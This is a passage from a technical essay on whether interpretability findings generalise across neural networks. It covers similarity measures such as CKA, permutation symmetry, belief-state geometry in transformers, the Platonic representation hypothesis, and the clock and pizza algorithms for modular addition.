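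Interpretability needs some version of universality because explaining one model takes so much work. Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to choose a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, go further and call the effort to understand language models practically doomed without universality. That seems too strong, since researchers could still study each important model separately, especially if programs did most of the searching. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that even then, people would need a theory of how models differ to make sense of thousands of separate results.

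### Five meanings of "the same"

Two networks can be the same in at least five ways:

1. They give the same outputs over some stated range of inputs.
2. They encode the same information, so anything a reader could extract from one network's activations could also be extracted from the other's.
3. They follow the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps, whichever parts carry the steps out.
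4. They have the same parts in the same places, such as a copying head in layer 9 of both.
5. They have the same weights up to relabelling, so renumbering the neurons of one network turns it into the other.

Networks with the same weights up to relabelling are also the same in the other respects, apart from how their parts are numbered. The reverse inferences mostly fail. For example, systems that give the same answers can use different algorithms. The model that adds by rotation gives the same answers as a person who carries digits, and small networks trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms, known as the clock and the pizza.

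Networks with the same outputs can also have very different activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 of the images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

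Encoding the same information doesn't guarantee the same outputs either, because later layers can use that information differently. For example, two networks might both encode the weather and the day of the week, but one might report only the weather and the other only the day. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but by "functional" it means what a reader could work out from the activations, not what the network outputs.

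### Swapping two neurons

A network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first neuron has incoming weights 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The second has incoming weights 0 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons output 2 and 1, and the network outputs 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

Now swap the neurons, so that each takes its weights along to its new place. The hidden layer holds 1 and 2, and the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. The same happens for any other inputs, because addition doesn't depend on order. Yet in a list of the network's six weights, every entry has changed:

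| | First neuron, in | Second neuron, in | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |
| After | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 3, 2 |

This is permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function. Averaging the two networks above weight by weight ignores this symmetry and produces a third network that computes a different function. For the inputs 1 and 3, both originals output 9, but their average outputs 2.5.

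Other changes besides reordering neurons leave a network's function unchanged. With ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones has no effect on the function. Braun and colleagues also list splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, and adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero. A sensible definition of "same weights" should allow for rescaling as well as reordering, and a comparison of parts has to work for networks that use different numbers of neurons for the same job.

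### Scoring the similarity of representations

Researchers therefore usually compare representations instead of weights. They run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activations of one layer from each network in tables X and Y. Each table has a row for every input and a column for every neuron in the layer. The researchers then subtract each column's average from every entry in that column.

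Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the most widely used score, centred kernel alignment or CKA. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX is a table with one entry for each pairing of a neuron from one network with a neuron from the other. Each entry is the sum, over all inputs, of the product of the two neurons' activations. The bars around a table denote the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

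The same CKA value can be computed by comparing inputs instead of neurons. A table for each network records how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree. The neurons therefore don't have to be matched between networks, and the layers can have different widths.

Reordering the neurons, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does change it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that if a score ignores every reversible linear change, it generally can't distinguish one representation from another once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

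The other common score, mutual nearest neighbours, depends only on which inputs lie close together in each network. For each input, a researcher finds the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network, counts how many appear on both lists and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs. A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbours in both networks, and 0 means that no input has any neighbours in common across the two (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026). Huh and colleagues used k = 10 when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world.

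Neither score means much without a baseline. With k = 10, chance alone gives a mutual-neighbour score of about 1% on 1,024 inputs and 0.001% on a million. A score of 1% on a million inputs would therefore be a thousand times better than chance, even though 99% of the neighbours differed. For CKA, if both layers have p neurons whose activations are independent random numbers, the expected score on n inputs is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 inputs, the expected score for two such unrelated layers is about 0.09 if each has 100 neurons and 0.5 if each has 1,000.

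Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that greater width or depth can inflate similarity scores. To correct for this, they use random permutation to estimate the score unrelated representations would get, then compare the real score with that estimate.

### When a score misleads

Even with a good baseline, two networks can score high despite performing different computations, or low despite performing the same one. Suppose two inputs, a and b, are each 1 or −1, so their product ab is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Three networks each have two neurons in their last hidden layer, and these neurons can have negative activations. The table compares network A with the other two over all four input combinations, with k = 1.

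| Network | Hidden neurons hold | Output | CKA with A | Mutual neighbours with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3a and ab | a + ab | | |
| B | 3a and b | a + b | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | a and 3ab | a + ab | 0.22 | 0 |

Networks A and B get nearly perfect similarity scores, even though A has to work out whether its inputs match and B does not. Both represent the feature *a* strongly, and it outweighs the weaker feature that distinguishes them. Networks A and C represent the same two quantities and give the same output, but both of their similarity scores are low. They differ only in how strongly they represent each quantity, and their output weights compensate for the difference.

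*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two trained networks that both compute whether a sum is odd or even can look less alike than either does to a network that computes only simple features. Lampinen (2025) explains in *Representation biases* that networks tend to represent simple features more strongly and more consistently than complex ones, so the simple features can dominate the comparison. Lampinen's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The arithmetic is orderly even though the stored values look like noise.

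The best example of a shared computation despite a low similarity score comes from recurrent networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures, two activation functions and various sizes and seeds. In one task, the network receives three streams of occasional signals, each 1 or −1, and has to remember the latest signal in each stream.

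A comparison of activations using SVCCA, a relative of CKA, grouped the networks by architecture and activation function. CKA gave similar results. In some cases a trained network looked more like an untrained network of the same architecture than like a trained network of a different architecture.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then looked at how the networks store memories. Each network has fixed points, states that it stays in if no new signal arrives. In the memory task, eight of these are stable, one for each combination of three remembered signals, and they sit roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them steer the state towards the right corner after a new signal. The researchers drew this as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures.

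They left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it was. The result is still good evidence that these networks share an algorithm that the similarity scores did not reveal. But the tasks were simple, and few researchers would expect to draw a complete graph like this for a language model.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

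In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They reason that two algorithms are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other, so they compare sets of networks rather than a single pair.

One test of whether two models share an algorithm uses altered copies of each, made by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It checks whether a model's representations are closer to those of its own altered copy or to those of the other model. If the models share an algorithm, the copy and the other model should each be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if a model's own copy is always closer.

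Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and check the order, or it can count to find duplicates. They built transformers by hand for four sorting procedures and two counting ones, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting, though all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

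On the names task, earlier researchers had traced one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. That fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in their training data and other details, so the low score may not be due to a difference in algorithms. The method also requires someone to first identify which parts of each model matter for the task.

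*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* looks for the shared parts directly. It trains one set of features on two image models at once, then finds a circuit for each class of object. A few hundred features common to both models' circuits were typically enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. This is closer than a similarity score to the test that Olah and colleagues wanted, but learning the features from both models together may make the models look more alike than separate analyses would.

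### Five ways a finding could generalise

Trott approaches the problem from the other end. Suppose a researcher finds that a certain attention head does a certain job in one model. Trott lists five axes of correspondence, which are respects in which the finding might also be true of another model:

- Functional: some part of the other model meets the same definition of the job, wherever it is.
- Developmental: the part appears at a similar point in training, for instance after two billion tokens.
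- Positional: the part is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the model.
- Relational: the part interacts with other parts in the same way. For example, some heads that copy earlier text rely on a head in a previous layer that attends to the preceding token.
- Configurational: the part corresponds to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations.

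In Trott's view, only agreement on the functional axis is strictly necessary for saying that two parts do the same thing, though agreement on the other axes strengthens the case. None of the five axes quite amounts to "the same algorithm", but the relational axis comes closest because it concerns how the steps fit together. The developmental axis is a useful addition because it compares the histories of two networks, which none of the five meanings of "the same" covers.

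To try out the framework, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token. They are about as favourable a test case as possible, because their job is simple and useful for predicting text. The models were Pythia transformers with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, trained with nine random seeds for each size. Trott ran all 36 models on ten short stories at 16 points in training, and calculated the average share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one just before it.

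In models of all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, less than 1% of the training text. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in their strongest heads' scores. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and the strongest heads gave a larger share of attention to the previous token.

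The location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, the heads seemed somewhat concentrated in the middle layers, but their locations agreed little beyond that. A researcher who had found the head in one Pythia model would have to search for it again in the next.

Trott identified heads by where they attend, without ablating them, so the study doesn't establish that the heads serve the same function in each model. All 36 models were also trained on the same text with similar recipes, which could account for some of the agreement in timing. That agreement is therefore weak evidence about how a model from another developer would turn out.

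### Multiple realisation

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about a closely related question, whether one kind of mental state can have many kinds of physical basis. Hilary Putnam observed that octopuses appear to feel pain although their nervous systems are built very differently from ours. If they do feel pain, then pain can't be identical to any particular state of the human brain. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by what causes it, what behaviour it produces and how it interacts with other mental states. Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in general. Economists have laws about money, for example, but coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common.

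Putnam's claim is about a combination of the senses above, the same functional organisation built from different parts. A functional state is partly defined by its relations to other internal states, so a giant lookup table with all the right outputs would not have the same functional organisation. For neural networks, the nearest equivalent is the same algorithm carried out by different neurons, heads or weights.

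Braun and colleagues cite similar work in biology, on detailed models of neurons in which considerably different components produce almost identical activity. But critics of multiple realisation ask which differences should count. Lawrence Shapiro gives the example of corkscrews. One that works by levers and one that relies on a straight pull are different realisations of a corkscrew, but a red one and a blue one are not, because colour plays no part in removing the cork. By this standard, swapping two neurons in a layer does not create a new realisation, whereas a network that sorts a list and one that counts duplicates are different realisations of the same input-output function.

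William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that the argument is persuasive largely because philosophers describe pain broadly enough for humans and octopuses to share it, but describe brains so finely that no two species match. Neuroscientists regularly treat brain areas in different species as the same. A similar mismatch in detail made the copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia look more different than they were.

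Jaegwon Kim made the point that matters most for universality, which is that a shared name does not justify extending results from one kind of thing to another. "Jade" is the name of two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample that a geologist has tested is jadeite, the results give no good reason to expect the same of nephrite. Likewise, if "the names circuit" covers two different mechanisms, one in GPT-2 and one in Pythia, experiments on GPT-2 give little evidence about Pythia. Fodor replied that useful generalisations often hold at the higher level anyway, as they do for money. A prediction about which name the model will output could still hold if the mechanism changed, but a prediction about the effect of removing a particular kind of head probably would not.

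## What a shared training objective determines inside a network

Nearly all language models are first trained on the same objective, predicting the next token. There is a good argument that this objective alone determines at least part of what a network must contain. A network can achieve a low loss only by keeping track of whatever in the earlier text helps predict what follows, so any network that predicts well must encode that information, whatever its architecture or random seed. If so, researchers can expect some findings to hold in models that nobody has studied.

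The argument mixes theorems with experimental findings. They are easier to tell apart in an example small enough to work through by hand.

### A worked belief update

One simple hidden Markov model is a machine with two hidden states, A and B. At each step it emits a 0 or a 1. The probability of a 0 is 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. After each symbol, the machine switches to the other state with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the symbols and starts with even odds on the two states.

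If the first symbol is 0, state A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and state B a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the belief in A is 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.727. The machine may have switched states since then, which lowers the belief to 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The next symbol will be 0 with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

This is Bayesian updating, and one formula covers it for any number of hidden states:

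η′ = ηT / sum(ηT)

Here η is the belief state, the list of probabilities the observer assigns to the hidden states. T is a table for the symbol that just appeared, and each entry is the probability of emitting that symbol and moving from the row's state to the column's state. For the symbol 0, the row for A is 0.72 and 0.08, and the row for B is 0.03 and 0.27. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), ηT is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum gives (0.682, 0.318) as before.

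If the second symbol is 1, the belief in A falls to 0.404. If the same two symbols arrive in the opposite order, the belief in A ends at 0.505, so predicting this source as well as possible requires more than a count of 0s and 1s. The belief state is sufficient for a history of any length, because the past affects the future only through the machine's present state.

The probability that the next symbol is 0 equals 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the belief in A. The probability of any longer run of future symbols is also a weighted sum of the beliefs. Histories that lead to nearby beliefs must therefore lead to similar predictions, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out. This gives the beliefs a geometry in which they are points on a line if there are two hidden states, and points in a triangle if there are three. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about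 one state.

### Which steps are theorems

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities give the lowest loss | Theorem |
| A recurrent network with the lowest possible loss keeps apart any histories that imply different futures | Theorem |
| A transformer does so too | Hypothesis with experimental support |
| A weighted sum of activations can recover the beliefs | Experimental finding |
| The same holds for networks that predict well but not perfectly | Experimental finding, mostly on small artificial tasks |

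The claim about the lowest loss is a standard result. In the two-state example, after a network has seen one 0, the next symbol is 0 with probability 0.641. Predicting that probability gives an average loss of 0.653 on that symbol, the lowest possible, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.693.

A recurrent network can predict the next token as well as possible only if its state holds all the information from the past that helps predict the entire future. This follows from a theorem that Shalizi and Crutchfield published in 2001 in computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) draws on this theorem.

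Training scores only the next token, but the entire future matters because two histories that give the same odds for the next token may give different odds for later ones. One of Shai and colleagues' sources emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 can be sure that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. Both should give even odds on the next symbol, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has only a one in four chance of being 0 for the second. A recurrent network that merged the two histories would predict the next symbol just as well, but it could no longer tell them apart when predicting the one after.

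A transformer can look back at the original tokens, so it could merge the histories at one position and separate them again at the next. Shai and colleagues therefore offer the claim about transformers only as a hypothesis. They expect the information to be present in the layers at each position, but possibly spread across several of them.

The theorem also applies only to perfect predictors. If a network predicting the two-state machine's output made the same prediction after 0 then 1 as after 1 then 0, its loss after those histories would be only about 0.0013 above the minimum. A network can therefore get very close to the minimum loss without encoding every distinction between histories.

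No theorem requires the information to be recoverable by a weighted sum, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

### Belief geometry in trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sources and looked for the beliefs in the residual stream. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The correct beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales and would be hard to produce by accident. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to these beliefs, the fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which history, the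 map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

For Mess3, though, the beliefs can be calculated from the next-token probabilities, so a network that represented only its next prediction would pass the same test. Another source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It avoids this problem because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The whole geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

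Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the test on transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. All developed essentially the same geometry, while networks with random weights did not. For transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, the angles between pairs of beliefs matched the theoretical angles with an R² of at least 0.99.

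Two of their sources can't come from any hidden Markov model with a finite number of states. One has a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit, and the other needs a further generalisation of quantum theory. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but their activations matched these compact descriptions far better than they matched beliefs based on the last three symbols. The networks had therefore learned a summary of how the past bears on the future, which need not be a list of probabilities for the states of some hidden machine.

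### How attention bends the update

Bayesian updating is recursive, because each new belief depends on the previous one. That suits a recurrent network, but a single attention layer has to process all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention in a one-layer transformer instead starts from the belief an observer would have before seeing any tokens, and adds a separate correction for each token.

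The two-state machine shows why this is only approximate. A single 0 raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.682, a correction of 0.182, and a single 1 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.278, a correction of −0.222. Each further step multiplies a correction by 0.8, because the machine may have switched states. After 0 then 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.182 − 0.222 = 0.423, close to the exact 0.404. But after four 0s in a row, the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.84.

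Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns in transformers trained on Mess3. After the attention layer, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections, at least for a middle range of the source's settings. The MLP layer then stretched and compressed this fractal into something close to the exact belief geometry. They also predicted how quickly attention should fall with distance. For one version of the source, attention should be multiplied by 0.55 with each additional token of distance, and the trained attention weights followed this closely.

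The theory also predicts that a transformer will need a second attention head when the factor is negative, because attention weights can't be. If the two-state machine switched with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, the factor would be −0.8, so a 0 that was evidence for A at one step would be evidence for B at the next. For versions of Mess3 with a negative factor, transformers with one head captured only part of the geometry and predicted worse. With two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

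Comparing transformers with recurrent networks gives unusually good evidence about what the training objective does and doesn't determine. The final geometry follows from the data, and recurrent networks have it too. The fractal in the middle of the transformer comes from the limits of attention, so we wouldn't expect one in a recurrent network.

### Belief states in large language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same geometry in six open language models that had not been trained for the task. Each model received a prompt of 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model and had to pick up the source's statistics as it read. The study used 40 sources and fitted linear probes to the last 5,000 positions. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

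These scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers also ran the models on sequences without the source's longer-range structure. For three of the four families of source, probes still recovered the beliefs that the most recent symbols would imply surprisingly well. A probe can presumably do part of the updating itself if the activations contain those symbols. For most sources, probes scored higher on the real sequences by roughly the margin the theory predicts, and this difference is better evidence than the raw scores.

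Balcells and colleagues then replaced the belief in a model's activations with a different one. In the later layers, this moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting random beliefs did not. So the models use at least part of what the probes found. But the next-token probabilities are a weighted sum of the beliefs, so the part of the belief that determines this sum could explain the effect on its own. It is still unclear whether the models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

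The researchers had also chosen sources that the models predicted well. Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues expect it to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a real language model would have to compress it. The compression may also leave gaps. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) cites research in which models passed standard tests for an internal model of the world but turned out to have an incoherent one.

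### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The networks compared in the belief-state experiments learned from the same source. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks converge even when their data and objectives differ. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and sentences as different shadows of one reality, and argue that networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of that reality.

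Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. The representations of models that could do more tasks were more alike. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how often a picture and its caption had the same nearest neighbours. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

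They suggest three causes:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach it.
- Training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger models.

All three reasons to expect convergence are plausible, but none guarantees it. Tasks constrain a network's outputs, and the network described earlier, with elephants in its hidden activations, shows how much a network's internals can vary while its outputs stay the same. Any convergence must therefore come mainly from the bias towards simplicity.

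Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world of separate events, where every picture or sentence corresponds to exactly one event. The networks in the proof learn to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. At the lowest loss, the similarity of two representations equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. Suppose two events each make up 1% of observations. They would coincide 0.01% of the time by chance. If they actually coincide 0.1% of the time, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 10, and the similarity is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. Pictures and sentences each match the events one to one, so these frequencies are the same for both, and an image network and a text network end up with the same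 similarities.

The main assumption doesn't hold in the real world, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No caption fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in free speech. Most language models are also trained on a different objective from the networks in the proof. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) tested how much the objective matters, using networks that learn to predict a representation of one view of the input from another view. On the same text, these networks' representations matched those of vision models as well after 21.6 million training samples as a next-token predictor's did after 900 million. So even if different objectives eventually produce the same representation, the amount of training they need can differ greatly.

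### What survives recalibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of vision and language models with their correction for width and depth. Depth matters because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

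They therefore proposed a weaker version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point by arranging measures of agreement in a partial order of strength. The Platonic claim is at the top, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

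*Back into Plato's Cave* casts doubt on the weaker version as well. It compared a vision model with a language model on collections of increasing size, and their score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may just be whatever other vehicles are available. In a much larger one, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose while a language model picks captions about the same make. The score for vision and language held steady only if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of its items. The agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is therefore mostly agreement about broad categories.

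Poor captions could be part of the reason, but longer ones stopped helping at 100 to 250 words. The paper also found that language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more with vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) did find a link with knowledge, and it was stronger with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 on detailed ones that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

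This supports the trend but not the strong hypothesis, because the researchers again compared ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, which measures coarse agreement. Vision and language models scored a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the gap will not close with scale. They report that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, and they attribute this to the data.

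Philosophical critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations become more alike, but argues that Huh and colleagues have not said what the representations converge on. The endpoint Huh and colleagues propose is a probability distribution over events, which is a fact about the world and not a representation of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. Models could agree simply because the text and pictures on the internet cover many of the same subjects.

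According to the argument from prediction, a network must encode whatever helps predict what comes next in its own data, so a vision model and a language model should agree only where pictures and text carry the same information. They probably agree on broad categories, because a photograph and a caption both usually show that something is a car. Two language models trained on similar text should overlap much more.

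### What the objective leaves open

Even for two such models, the objective only sets a minimum for the information they must keep. A network that stored its entire history would satisfy the theorem, because it could work out the beliefs when it needed them. The shared part may also be a small fraction of what a network represents. The beliefs for Mess3 take up 2 of the 64 dimensions in the residual stream. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between vision and language models, though the language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. The objective doesn't determine how a network uses the remaining dimensions.

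A model of ordinary text can't keep everything that would help it predict the next word. Two models with nearly equal losses can drop different distinctions, just as they can drop different rare facts, and which distinctions they drop may depend on their size, architecture or seed.

A researcher also cannot infer a network's algorithm from the fact that it encodes a belief. The hand-built transformer and the trained ones solve the same task with different representations. Similarly, small networks can learn modular addition by either the clock or the pizza algorithm.

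The objective constrains a network least on inputs unlike the training data. The source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit can never emit three 0s in a row, because any three consecutive symbols include the fixed 1. If an observer sees 000 anyway, the Bayesian formula divides zero by zero, so the observer's belief is undefined. Two networks could predict this source as well as possible and represent identical beliefs after every history it can produce, yet respond differently to 000. Their training loss would be the same, because 000 never occurs in the training data.

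## Networks that solve the same task by different computations

Two networks can give the same answer for every possible input but compute it differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, where counting starts again from zero when it reaches the modulus, as on a clock face. For example, 5 + 4 = 2 when the modulus is 7, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Researchers can check every possible input, since a modulus of 59, a common choice, gives only 3,481 pairs of numbers.

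### The clock

Suppose a network places the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle. Each step is w = 360°/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so the number a sits at the angle wa, and the network stores it as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). To add two numbers it has to add their angles, but it holds only the cosines and sines. Two identities from school trigonometry solve this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

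sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, so its pair is (−0.223, −0.975). The number 4 is at 205.7 degrees, so its pair is (−0.901, −0.434). The cosine of the sum is 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.22, and the sine is 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.97. That point is at 102.9 degrees, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). Here the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the rest score less. With 59 numbers on the circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.994, which leaves little room for error. Trained networks therefore use several circles, each with a different step size, and add up the scores.

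This algorithm, called the clock, has to multiply one input by another, as in cos(wa) cos(wb). An attention layer can do that because it multiplies activations by attention weights that also depend on the input.

### The pizza

A network can avoid the multiplication by averaging the two points instead. The midpoint between 5 and 4 is (−0.562, −0.704), which lies inside the circle. Another pair of identities describes where midpoints fall:

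½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint's distance from the centre therefore depends only on the difference a − b. The sum determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. For example, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7 lie on one line, at 51.4 degrees on one side of the centre and 231.4 degrees on the other. The algorithm is called the pizza because the lines for the seven possible sums divide the disc into slices.

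The network still has to give both ends of a line the same answer, which it can do by doubling the angle. Twice 51.4 degrees is 102.9 degrees, and twice 231.4 degrees is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees. ReLU neurons can approximate the doubling without multiplying inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. For 5 and 4, this approximation gives an angle of about 100 degrees, which is still closest to the angle for 2, the correct answer.

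With exact doubling, the pizza's score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. The pizza is thus more confident about some sums than others, even when the answer is the same:

| Sum modulo 7 | Midpoint's distance from centre | Pizza's lead over the next-best answer | Clock's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
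| 5 + 4 = 2 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 + 6 = 2 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The pizza algorithm fails completely on numbers opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the algorithm can still easily get nearly opposite pairs wrong.

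### How architecture moved networks between them

Neel Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm in a small transformer trained on modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and reported that some used the pizza algorithm instead. One of their two main models had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention weights, so its attention could only add its inputs together.

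Two measurements distinguished these models. The first measured how much confidence in the right answer depended on a − b, on a scale where 0 means that the difference determines confidence completely. The fixed-attention model scored 0.17, so its confidence depended mostly on the difference, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The ordinary model scored 0.85. The second measurement compared the effects of making the same small change to each input's representation, which are identical if a network uses only the average of its inputs. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention model and 33% in the ordinary one.

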